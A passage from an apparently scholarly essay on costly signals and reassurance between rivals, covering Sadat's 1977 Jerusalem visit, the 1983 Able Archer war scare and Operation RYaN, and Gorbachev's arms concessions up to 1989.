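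In this table, Egypt is greedy, meaning it would exploit Israel if it could. A costly signal would expose that greed, but a commitment works even with a greedy Egypt because it takes away the choice to exploit Israel, which makes Egypt's motives matter less.

Egypt's concession succeeds only if Israel prefers a peace without Sinai to a peace with it. If Israel would rather accept the concession and keep the land, Egypt gets its worst outcome. This may be why Sadat did not bind himself fully in November 1977. He made war harder for Egypt by losing its allies, but he repeated his demand for the land and said that a state of war still existed.

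Reisinger added nine more games and found that in nine of the twelve, each side wants to be the only one to commit. If both commit, both end up worse off than if neither had. Something similar happened after the visit, when Sadat had publicly committed himself to demanding full Israeli withdrawal and Begin to keeping the West Bank, though these were commitments to demands, not to restraint.

### A policy that depended on one man

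Sadat told the Knesset that he had consulted no other Arab head of state about the visit. He had not sought his foreign minister's consent either. An Israeli prime minister could hardly have acted this way. The Camp David agreement required Israel to remove its settlements from Sinai, and Begin had to take it to the Knesset, which approved it by 84 votes to 19.

In *Building trust between enemies*, Chang Liao (2012) counts Egypt and Israel among five cases suggesting that non-democracies can reassure rivals with costly signals just as democracies can. Liao also argues that less vulnerable states are more likely to make the first move. Sadat's visit does not fit that claim well if Weizman was right about the Egyptian army.

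Berenji (2020), in *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, explains the gamble with prospect theory, the finding that people take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. Sadat had never accepted the loss of Sinai, and hoped that reassuring Israel would make it feel safe enough to return the territory. The explanation is persuasive, but it would not have reassured Gur. The same loss had led Sadat to gamble on war in 1973, so his boldness in 1977 was not in itself a sign of peaceful aims. The boldness was also Sadat's own, and nobody in Israel could know whether Egypt's next president would share it.

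### Did land, money and distance do the work?

A rival view holds that the visit was good theatre and that the treaty rested on interests. The Center for Israel Education argues that Egypt would have had no territorial reason to deal with Israel if it had not lost Sinai in 1967. Carter also did much to bring the treaty about. *Jimmy Carter and the United States in the 1979 Egypt-Israel Peace Treaty* describes how he separated the two leaders at Camp David, took a single American draft back and forth until both accepted it, and used the promise of American friendship and aid, and the threat of withdrawing them, as leverage.

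The treaty's military annex also reduced the need for trust. It let Egypt keep one division in western Sinai, near the Suez Canal, and allowed only international forces and Egyptian civil police in the strip along the Israeli border. An Egyptian army would have had to cross a wide desert in full view before it could attack. The Center for Israel Education explains that another article of the treaty gave it priority over Egypt's other obligations, including its defence pacts with Arab states.

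But most of these conditions existed before 1977. Israel had held Sinai for ten years, and American mediation had produced limited agreements in 1974 and 1975, with buffer zones between the armies. Sadat had said in 1971 that he was willing to sign a peace agreement. None of this produced a full peace, and in the autumn of 1977 Carter was still trying to convene a general conference in Geneva. The visit replaced that plan with direct talks and persuaded Begin's cabinet that a deal with Egypt was worth pursuing. It did not persuade the Israeli public to give up land. Support for that came with a specific agreement, and after Camp David 70 percent of Peled's respondents endorsed evacuating the Sinai settlements. The visit probably made the negotiation possible, while the American guarantees and the empty desert made the agreement safe enough to sign.

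### After Sadat

On 6 October 1981 Islamist soldiers killed Sadat at a parade marking the anniversary of the 1973 war. Israel still held the eastern part of Sinai, which it was due to hand over six months later, so the hawks' question was now urgent. The new president, Hosni Mubarak, said that Egypt would keep the treaty, and Israel completed its withdrawal on schedule in April 1982.

Mubarak had good reason to keep his word during those six months, because Egypt would not have recovered the rest of Sinai if he had broken it. Afterwards Israel no longer had that leverage. Egypt recalled its ambassador later in 1982, during Israel's war in Lebanon, and the two countries settled into what both called a cold peace. Yet Egypt did not rejoin a military coalition against Israel. From 2011 onwards it moved troops and armour into the restricted border zone, but it did so to fight militants in Sinai,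 and largely with Israel's agreement. American military aid gave the Egyptian army its own stake in the treaty. The treaty survived Mubarak's fall in 2011 and a year of government by the Muslim Brotherhood, which had long opposed it.

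## The 1983 war scare and the Able Archer exercise

Sadat went to Jerusalem because he knew that Israelis distrusted him. In 1983 few American officials saw any need to reassure the Soviet Union in a similar way, since they assumed Moscow knew that the United States would not start a war. Soviet leaders said they feared an American nuclear attack, but American analysts mostly took this for propaganda. That November, while NATO staffs rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in the Able Archer exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed their aircraft. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the situation was.

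### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, spoke to a closed meeting of KGB officers. Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, according to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA (Fischer 1997). The KGB and Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, would work together to detect it in a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its foreign stations that the task had become especially urgent and ordered them to keep a continual watch.

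The programme rested on the reasonable premise that a government planning a nuclear war might hide its decision, but some of its preparations would be visible. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, describes the signs that Soviet and East German intelligence proposed to watch for, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners and receptions, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections to safety. The Centre also told its London station to monitor the price of donated blood, although British donors were not paid.

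Fischer traces this method to the German invasion of 1941. Stalin had distrusted secret reports, which an enemy could plant, and wanted indirect signs that no one could fake. Soviet intelligence watched mutton prices in occupied Europe, expecting the Germans to slaughter sheep for winter coats before they attacked. But Hitler planned to win by autumn and ordered no coats, so the prices gave no warning. Andropov's generation remembered the disaster that followed, and RYaN's designers told their officers to assume the worst.

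Most of RYaN's signs also appear in peacetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 10,000, and that a certain sign appears in 90 percent of the weeks before an attack and in 10 percent of ordinary weeks. Seeing the sign raises the chance of an attack only to about 9 in 10,000. Four such signs together would raise it to about 40 percent if they were independent. But a large military exercise could produce all four at once, and they would then provide little more evidence than one. Because such exercises took place every autumn, an analyst who treated the signs as independent would overestimate the chance of an attack each year.

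The reporting rules made the problem worse because readers in Moscow could not tell which reports the KGB's stations doubted. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that stations had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. His own station ignored the RYaN instructions until it realised that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 it sent some reports that Gordievsky later thought might have fed the alarm, according to a 1989 memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode (2021).

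RYaN was also a computer project. The KGB wanted a program that would weigh thousands of military, political and economic factors and show when the Soviet Union had become dangerously weak. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* that the program's database held 40,000 factors and that the program rated Soviet power in 1984 at 45 percent of American power.

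Miles argues that this system was far too unfinished in 1983 to have caused a crisis. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about it had not been made. The services did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and the East German spymaster Markus Wolf thought the whole effort was a waste of time. Miles is convincing about the computer, but the orders of February 1983 did not depend on it, and officers abroad were already collecting and reporting signs of war by hand.

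The evidence about Andropov's beliefs is mixed. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was the first Soviet leader since Stalin who seemed to believe that the Americans might launch a surprise attack. But in July 1981, two months after announcing RYaN, Andropov told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting.

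### Pershing II and missile defence

In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe in answer to the Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at it. These included the Pershing II, due to arrive in West Germany from late 1983. In its February 1983 instructions, the Centre estimated that Soviet leaders would have roughly 20 minutes to react after detecting missiles launched from the United States, while a Pershing II's whole flight would take four to six minutes. The Pershing II was also accurate enough to destroy a command bunker, so it might kill the people who would have to order retaliation.

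This was a security dilemma of the kind Jervis described. West European governments wanted the Pershings because the SS-20s frightened them. To Soviet commanders, the Pershings looked like first-strike weapons, and the best defence might be to destroy them before launch. Fischer infers from the wording of the KGB instructions that the Soviet high command planned to do this if RYaN gave warning of an attack.

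On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Reagan meant it as an escape from mutual destruction, but Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, called it a bid to disarm his country. His reasoning had some logic, since an imperfect shield would be little use against a full Soviet attack but might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, privately told an American journalist that his country could not match American technology without an economic and perhaps a political revolution.

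Reagan guessed in his diary that the missile shield might take 20 years or more to build, and the first Pershing II missiles did not reach West Germany until after the November exercise. Both weapons gave Soviet leaders more reason to worry about the late 1980s than about an attack in autumn 1983.

### Probes and speeches

From February 1981 the United States also tested Soviet defences. American bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on. Squadrons flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, several times in some weeks and not at all in others. According to Fischer, the flights were meant to keep Moscow uncertain as well as to find gaps in its warning system.

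The navy did the same at sea. In August and September 1981 a fleet of 83 American and allied ships slipped into the Norwegian Sea by keeping radio silence and sending false radar signals. In the spring of 1983, 40 ships, including three aircraft carriers, exercised in the north-west Pacific and came within 720 kilometres of the Kamchatka peninsula. Carrier aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. The Soviet government protested that American planes had flown 32 kilometres into its airspace, and it punished or transferred some of the air defence officers who had failed to stop them.

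Fischer points out that the first probes came three months before Andropov launched RYaN, and suspects they helped cause it. They can't be the whole explanation, because Andropov had already given Wolf a gloomy account of American plans in February 1980, when Jimmy Carter was still president.

The American government hoped the manoeuvres would deter Soviet aggression. But a United States preparing a surprise attack would also have wanted to learn which Soviet radars switched on and how close a carrier could get undetected. A greedy state would have been at least as likely to order the flights as a security-seeking one, so a Soviet observer who knew only about the flights had reason to trust Washington less.

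In June 1982 Reagan told the British Parliament that the march of freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the ash heap of history, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an evil empire. He was predicting that communism would fail and did not threaten an attack, but that distinction mattered less to a government that already feared subversion as well as invasion.

Reagan struggled to see why the Soviets would fear an American attack. He wondered in his diary what they had "that anyone would want". That is a good reason to doubt that the United States would start a war of conquest, but Soviet planners were worried about an attack meant to disarm them.

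### The airliner and the false alarm

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Kamchatka and Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. Local air defence units had been tense since the American overflights that spring. American intelligence agencies eventually agreed that the Soviets probably had not known it was a civilian plane. That month Kryuchkov privately told the East German security minister that the Soviets would not have fired if they had known.

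Neither government considered that the other might have made a mistake. Reagan called the shooting an act of barbarism and blamed the kind of society that had produced it. In a secret memorandum, the Soviet Defence Ministry and the KGB told the Politburo that American intelligence had planned the flight. They said the plane would gather data on Soviet air defences if it got through, and that Washington could use the deaths in a worldwide campaign against the Soviets if they shot it down. The campaign that followed seemed to confirm this. Fischer thinks it looked arranged in advance because of its size and because it matched Reagan's earlier speeches. On 29 September Andropov announced that recent events had "completely" dispelled any illusion that the Reagan administration might change for the better.

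Three days earlier, Soviet early-warning satellites had reported incoming missiles from the United States. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided almost at once that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. Miles argues that commanders who seriously expected an attack would have challenged him. This is good evidence that the officers on duty that night did not seriously expect one, although they may also have stayed calm because they distrusted a satellite system that was only a year old.

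### What NATO rehearsed

Every autumn NATO held a series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. The 1983 series included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence. It ended with Able Archer, a command post exercise in which headquarters staffs exchanged messages without moving any troops.

In the exercise's scenario, fighting between Soviet and American clients in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers. Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they crossed into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responded with its own chemical weapons. When that failed, its staffs practised requesting and receiving permission to use nuclear weapons, first against cities in Eastern Europe and then in an all-out attack.

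NATO ran a version of this exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence always listened. But NATO and US Air Force records show at least four new features in 1983, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a private research group in Washington. A British summary, printed in a second State Department note, describes the most important. NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at general alert, but this time messages moved them up to it from normal readiness one stage at a time, which might have sounded like a countdown to an eavesdropper. Jones and colleagues add that staffs moved to their alternate war headquarters, that some speakers mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes", and that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

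The White House tried to make the exercise less alarming. The original plan had given parts to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with brief appearances by Reagan and Vice President George Bush. The National Security Council had them all stay out to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. This reassurance required little of the White House and was hard for Moscow to see. Soviet intelligence could have learned something from the leaders' absence only if it knew about the earlier plan, and a government about to launch a real attack would also have kept its leaders out of the rehearsal.

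### What Soviet forces did

Accounts differ about when the exercise began. British intelligence said 2 November, while General Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, said 3 November. Nate Jones, in the letter *War Scare* (2017), used a US Air Force report to dispute the 2 November date. The nuclear part ran from 7 to 11 November.

| Date in November 1983 | Event |
|---|---|
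| 1 | Soviet, East German, Czechoslovak and Polish listening units start to concentrate on the exercise. |
| 2 | Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany go on heightened alert. |
| 4 | Soviet air units stop all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have more aircraft ready for combat. |
| 5 | Perroots reads about the alert in East Germany and advises against an American one. |
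| 7 | The nuclear part of the exercise begins, on the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. |
| 8 or 9 | The KGB asks its West European stations about an American alert, which had not happened. |
| 11 | The exercise ends. Soviet air units in East Germany return to normal training. |

Each regiment in the East German force had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron found that its planes no longer balanced properly and got permission to leave off the jamming equipment. Perroots's analysts took this to mean the crews were loading a set of weapons they had never carried. Soviet helicopters also moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

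Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether American forces should raise their own alert level. Perroots said they should keep watching, because there was too little evidence to justify raising it. It was December before he saw a report that the Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert and had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In January 1989, as he retired from the Defense Intelligence Agency, he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known.

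His decision may have reassured the Soviets more than anything else the Americans did that month, though he had not intended it as a signal. According to Gordievsky, the Centre's analysts expected a real attack to start from the NATO alert stage that the exercise was simulating. If the Americans had armed real aircraft in response to the Soviets arming theirs, it would have looked like the start of that attack.

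### The argument that the danger was real

Perroots's complaint led to an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advised the White House. Its members and staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board's report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), released publicly in 2015, concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer any NATO strike launched under cover of the exercise, but it acknowledged that it could not tell how deep Soviet worry went.

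The board had strong evidence of what Soviet units did but weaker evidence of why they did it, because it had no records of Soviet decisions and had to infer the leaders' thinking from aircraft movements.

Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that the KGB feared Able Archer itself. He remembered a telegram suggesting that American bases had gone on alert, perhaps as the start of a countdown to a nuclear strike. The telegram is not among the KGB documents he later published, and no copy has been found in the archives. Most books that call the episode a near miss rely on his account, directly or through one another. But he told his debriefers nothing about the Soviet military alert, and Perroots stresses that Gordievsky did not know of it. The aircraft movements are therefore evidence of Soviet concern that does not depend on his account.

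In 2021 the State Department printed Perroots's memorandum in an official history. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replied that people who read the memorandum as evidence of a near miss were relying on one passage, which gave the opinion of Perroots's analysts. The department later withdrew 15 pages on the exercise from its history, after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum. The National Security Archive (2025) republished those pages, along with an article from a confidential Soviet General Staff journal of February 1984. Its author wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises were so close to real combat conditions that they were hard to tell from preparations for a large-scale attack. The article shows that Soviet officers discussed the danger among themselves, when they were not trying to influence a Western audience, but it is weaker evidence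 on whether anyone mistook Able Archer for attack preparations in November 1983.

### The argument that there was no war scare

Miles found little alarm in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. An East German military report, written beforehand, described the exercise's script accurately and noted that its escalation to nuclear war did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Czechoslovak report gave Able Archer barely more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war.

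Soviet veterans mostly agree. General Viktor Esin of the missile forces recalled that commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise. General Andrian Danilevich remembered great tension but never a "war scare". Mikhail Gorbachev, then in the Politburo, said the matter had not come to his attention. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo discussed only domestic business. It had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, and Miles reasons that it would surely have met over a possible nuclear attack.

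These sources have weaknesses too. Soviet commanders may not have shared their worst fears with East Berlin or Prague, and retired generals have little reason to admit that a training exercise frightened them. Most of the veterans spoke years later. Still, it would be hard to explain why a secret panic went unmentioned in the allied reports, the Politburo's agenda and nearly every memoir.

Miles also argues that the Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear use and a real attack would have been easiest to hide. It would have been odd for people who feared an attack to end the alert then. But the advisory board found that flights stayed suspended until 10 November and that the alert was over by the 11th, when the exercise finished. If the board's dates are right, the timing suggests instead that Soviet units stayed ready for about as long as they thought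 the danger lasted.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether Soviet leaders feared an American first strike with whether they mistook Able Archer for preparations for one. Some Soviet leaders did fear that the United States was acquiring the means to strike first. Sergei Tarasenko, a Soviet diplomat, recalled that late in 1983 his superior, Georgy Kornienko, showed him a top-secret KGB paper which reported that the Americans had prepared everything for a first strike. But Kornienko later said that Able Archer had never come to his attention. Soviet leaders could have feared the United States for years and still recognised Able Archer as an exercise.

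The evidence supports a real, long-term fear in Moscow and a serious precautionary alert by Soviet air units, but not the popular story that the Kremlin was about to launch its missiles. Still, Miles's evidence doesn't rule out the escalation Perroots feared, in which the two air forces would have answered each other's alerts step by step, even though neither leadership had believed at the start that war was coming.

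### How Reagan's view changed

In October 1983, Reagan watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer, he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. It is unclear what prompted this. The State Department's historians found no evidence that anyone had briefed him on the Soviet alert.

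In 1988 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, played down the change. He said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to get concessions, and that the United States should ignore them either way. Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. Fischer adds an electoral motive, since polls showed Reagan's harsh language about the Soviet Union was what voters liked least about him.

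The diary fits McFarlane's account only in part. Reagan did call the Soviets paranoid, but he concluded that he should say something to them about it. He may well have planned to negotiate all along. The new idea seems to have been that he had to deal with Soviet fear as well as Soviet ambition. In another note, quoted by the National Security Archive, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to explore this face to face.

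### The speech of January 1984

On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a televised address on relations with the Soviet Union. He called for dialogue and said the two countries had a common interest in avoiding war. He then imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally. He suggested the four would talk about their children and work, and would not argue about their governments.

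Two days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told a conference in Stockholm that the American administration was thinking in terms of war and that deeds mattered more than words. Soviet precautions continued for most of the year. The army disrupted its normal rotation of troops in central Europe and held back the trucks it usually lent for the harvest.

Reagan's speech in January 1984 did little to show that his intentions were peaceful, because a president with aggressive aims would also have wanted to sound peaceful then. There was an election coming in November, and there were huge protests in Western Europe against American missiles.

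American actions had not changed either. The first of the new missiles had arrived in late November, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the arms talks in Geneva in protest. Work on missile defence continued. Reagan also told his audience that America's recovered strength may have surprised the Soviet leaders, and he presented that strength as the basis for negotiation. This made sense to Americans who believed that weakness invited aggression, but it was a poor way to begin reassuring a government whose main worry was American superiority.

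Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, described that worry in a memorandum the same month. He judged that Soviet leaders were very nervous about the military balance five to ten years later, but not very nervous about an immediate clash. If he was right, a president's promise not to attack did not address their main fear, because Reagan would leave office by January 1989 at the latest and the missiles would remain.

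Postponing the Pershings would have been a costlier signal, because a United States that wanted them for a first strike would have given up much more than one that wanted them for deterrence. But postponement would have left Western Europe facing the SS-20s, and allied governments had taken great political risks to accept the Pershings. After years of Soviet campaigning against the deployment, Moscow might also have concluded that pressure worked. Arms talks did not resume until March 1985, and the Pershings stayed until the INF Treaty of 1987 removed them along with the SS-20s.

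### Soviet fear as a signal

If the Soviet Union was truly afraid, it needed Washington to believe so, but a Soviet government that only wanted to stop the American missile deployment in Europe would also have claimed to be afraid. The claims were partly for show. Soviet authorities staged peace rallies and broadcast one of Stalin's wartime speeches. Fischer thinks they were preparing the public for lower living standards, but he also thinks the underlying fear was real.

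In the spring of 1984 the British ambassador, Oliver Wright, brought his government's concern to the State Department. The department's intelligence officers prepared a sceptical briefing, which one of them said was meant to discourage the British. Some Americans suspected London of using the scare to make Reagan soften his language. In May the American intelligence agencies concluded in a formal estimate that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The estimate's chief author, Fritz Ermarth, thought the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans", and according to the National Security Archive he still thought so decades later.

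A month later the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a different analysis. Casey's staff listed Soviet actions that had hurt the Soviet Union itself, such as keeping trucks from the harvest, extending soldiers' service and switching tractor factories to tank production. Casey argued that this self-inflicted harm made the expressions of fear more believable. Reagan called the events in the analysis "really scary".

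The logic of costly signals counts against the propaganda theory. A frightened state accepts a poorer harvest because it gets better defences, while a state that is only pretending loses the food and gains little. But a state preparing to attack would also have kept its trucks and built more tanks, and Casey himself described the measures as signs of increasing aggressiveness. The measures showed that Moscow was serious, but not whether it was frightened or greedy.

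The advisory board mainly criticised the analysts for settling on one explanation instead of comparing the risks of being wrong. Suppose the analysts thought there was a 20 percent chance that the Soviet fear was real, and that ignoring a real fear would be 50 times as harmful as taking a feigned one seriously. On average, ignoring the fear would do more than 12 times as much harm as taking it seriously. An analyst could therefore think the Soviets were probably bluffing and still advise the president to act as though their fear was real.

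### An open society and a closed intelligence service

The board attributed part of the error to an assumption that adversaries think like Americans. American officials knew that the United States would not start a nuclear war, and they assumed the Kremlin knew it too. Living in a democracy probably made this assumption easier, because the officials could see how many people a president would have to persuade to start such a war and how quickly the plan would leak.

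Dobrynin writes that after Stalin's death Soviet leaders regarded the American political system as the best guarantee against an unprovoked attack, which is close to what Kydd argued about democracies. By the early 1980s, he says, Andropov and some others had changed their minds, and he quotes Andropov's explanation that Reagan was unpredictable. Soviet confidence in the guarantee had depended on who was president more than American officials realised.

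RYaN's officers worked in open societies and could watch almost anything. They could count cars outside a ministry, visit a meat plant or read the newspapers. But their reports went into a closed system, where the Centre had already decided what the information meant. Officers in London had to pass on alarming reports even when they doubted them, and no legislature, newspaper or rival party in Moscow could challenge the Centre's assumption that British hospitals paid for blood. More openness in the West would have given the officers more to observe without changing how the Centre interpreted it.

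The United States was less open than its officials assumed, even to the officials themselves. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, recalled that nobody wrote anything down about the probes of Soviet airspace. The analysts who prepared the May 1984 estimate conceded that they had not compared Soviet and American actions in detail. Soviet radar operators may have known more about American provocations than the people in Washington who were judging whether Moscow had reason to be afraid.

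Some of the best reassurance the Soviets received in November 1983 came from their own spying. Rupp could see from inside NATO headquarters that the alliance was not mobilising. Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff later said that the military listened every hour to the test signal on NATO's nuclear command network, and believed it would recognise a real order to fire. NATO had not meant the Soviets to have either source, so the Soviets had less reason to suspect that the evidence was staged.

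## Gorbachev's concessions and Western trust, 1985 to 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985, sixteen months after Able Archer. Over the next six years he conceded more than any previous Soviet leader, and Western governments slowly came to believe that his concessions were sincere. Kydd used these years as the main case for the reassurance model, and they support it better than any other case.

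Trust was low on both sides at the start. Reagan had said at his first press conference as president, in 1981, that Soviet leaders reserved the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat". Many of his officials believed that Moscow had broken every arms agreement it had ever signed. Gorbachev complained in 1985 that the Americans promised stability while trying to wreck the military balance.

### The test moratorium

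On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, and Soviet tests did not resume until February 1987. The United States went on testing throughout. Reagan's officials called the pause propaganda and pointed out that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests.

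In *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, Walsh (2007) reports Kydd's conclusion that the Soviet proposals of 1985 to stop nuclear testing and the deployment of medium-range missiles had little effect on American beliefs. The theory predicts this. A greedy Soviet Union could have paused after a round of tests and resumed whenever it liked. It would also have welcomed a freeze on missiles, because its SS-20s were already in place while NATO's new missiles were still arriving.

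Still, a pause of eighteen months was longer than a publicity stunt required, and Soviet weapons designers lost that testing time while their American rivals continued. The American reaction is also weak evidence about trust, because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and so had reason to call the pause propaganda whatever it thought of Gorbachev. Khrushchev had answered a similar American pause in 1963 because he already wanted a treaty.

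### The INF Treaty

On 8 December 1987, in Washington, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed a "zero option" for such missiles in 1981, before NATO had deployed any of its new ones, and many people assumed he expected Moscow to refuse. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors from each side watched the other cut up or blow up its missiles, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country.

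Gorbachev had made other concessions to get the treaty. He stopped insisting that the United States limit its missile defence programme in return, and he agreed to scrap the SS-23, a newer missile that his generals wanted to keep. Kydd's 2005 book calls the treaty the "first important costly signal" from Moscow.

The inspections are better evidence for this than the unequal cuts. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for four decades, and admitting them was riskier for a state that planned to cheat than for an honest one. The cuts are weaker evidence because a greedy Soviet Union would also have wanted what it got in return. It gave up a larger arsenal but got rid of the Pershing II, whose short flight time had alarmed its commanders in 1983. Bowen recounts Western critics' argument that the treaty removed weapons that offset the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks while leaving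 that advantage untouched.

Gorbachev received a hero's welcome in Washington and told the Politburo afterwards that the West's "image of the enemy" was beginning to crumble. The Senate approved the treaty the following May by 93 votes to 5. But Reagan kept repeating a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and the treaty's thorough inspections reduced the need for trust. An American intelligence estimate of 1 December 1988 found that Gorbachev's reforms had not yet changed the basic elements of Soviet defence policy.

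### Leaving Afghanistan

In February 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw its soldiers from Afghanistan, where it had about 100,000, and the last of them left a year later. The 1979 invasion had persuaded many Americans that the Soviets had used the friendlier relations of the 1970s as cover for expansion, so the withdrawal removed one of their main reasons for distrusting the Soviet Union.

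Kydd counts the withdrawal from Afghanistan among the costly signals that changed American minds. But a greedy state might also abandon a war it was losing, particularly when the other side was receiving American missiles. The Soviet Union also kept sending weapons and money to its allies in Kabul, whose government fell several months after the Soviet Union itself collapsed. The withdrawal showed that Gorbachev, unlike his predecessors, was willing to accept a defeat, but it was weaker evidence of how he would act where the Soviet Union was winning.

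### The speech of December 1988

Western Europe's main fear was the size of the Soviet army. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev told the Politburo in March 1988 that arms control was moving towards conventional forces, and asked it to "prepare the cards" for him to play. In May he raised with Reagan a Warsaw Pact proposal that each side withdraw 500,000 troops from Europe.

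On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000, without asking for anything in return. A newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, put those forces at 5.3 million, so the cut would remove about one serviceman in eleven within two years. According to the *Speech to the United Nations, 1988* (Gorbachev 1988), six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* put the withdrawal from those countries at 50,000 of about 500,000 troops, along with 5,000 tanks.

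The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, a sceptical American analysis of the time, set the wider cuts in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union against the forces that would remain between the Atlantic and the Urals:

| Weapon | Soviet cut | Warsaw Pact's advantage over NATO after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 10,000 | 2 to 1 |
| Artillery systems | 8,500 | 2.5 to 1 |
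| Combat aircraft | 800 | 3 to 2 |

Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault landing and river-crossing units, a smaller concession that may have revealed more about Soviet intentions. The Soviet army would have badly needed these units in East Germany for an advance to the Rhine, but had little use for them there if it didn't plan to attack. The Heritage Foundation, still sceptical, reasonably asked whether the withdrawn tanks would be destroyed or simply moved further east.

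The announcement astonished American analysts. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told senators that anyone predicting such a cut a week earlier would have been called crazy. His office had struggled to get people to consider even a cut of 50,000 to 60,000.

The speech was also dangerous for Gorbachev at home. Senior officers opposed unilateral cuts, and he knew how badly the army had taken Khrushchev's. He won the leadership's consent by outlining his plan without the numbers. Bowen argues that American officials accepted the announcement as sincere because they could see this political risk.

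But the risk to Gorbachev also gave American officials a reason to hold back. If he angered his generals, they might remove him and reverse his policies, and each concession made this more likely. American officials could therefore believe Gorbachev without trusting the Soviet Union. Their fear was reasonable. In August 1991 hard-liners tried to overthrow him, among them the defence minister and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB chief who had worked on Operation RYaN.

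Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush both met Gorbachev on Governors Island in New York on the day of the speech, but they reacted differently. Reagan told him that the United States was on his side over his reforms. Bush asked for "a little time to review the issues". The National Security Archive describes his new team as distinctly more sceptical. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said that Gorbachev was interested in making trouble within the Western alliance and thought a "peace offensive" was the best way to do it. In May Bush said in a speech in Texas that "promises are never enough".

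A presidential directive that September set out what would be enough: changes in Soviet forces and institutions "which can only be reversed at great cost". Few official documents match the theory of costly signals so closely. American intelligence confirmed in October that the promised withdrawals were going ahead and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, but added that most of the withdrawals made military sense anyway.

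The National Security Archive (2008) argues that Bush's hesitation lost at least a year of dramatic arms reductions. This may be right, since the Soviet documents show that Gorbachev was ready for rapid progress. But Bush could not read those documents, and he had to consider that a successor might want the tanks back.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

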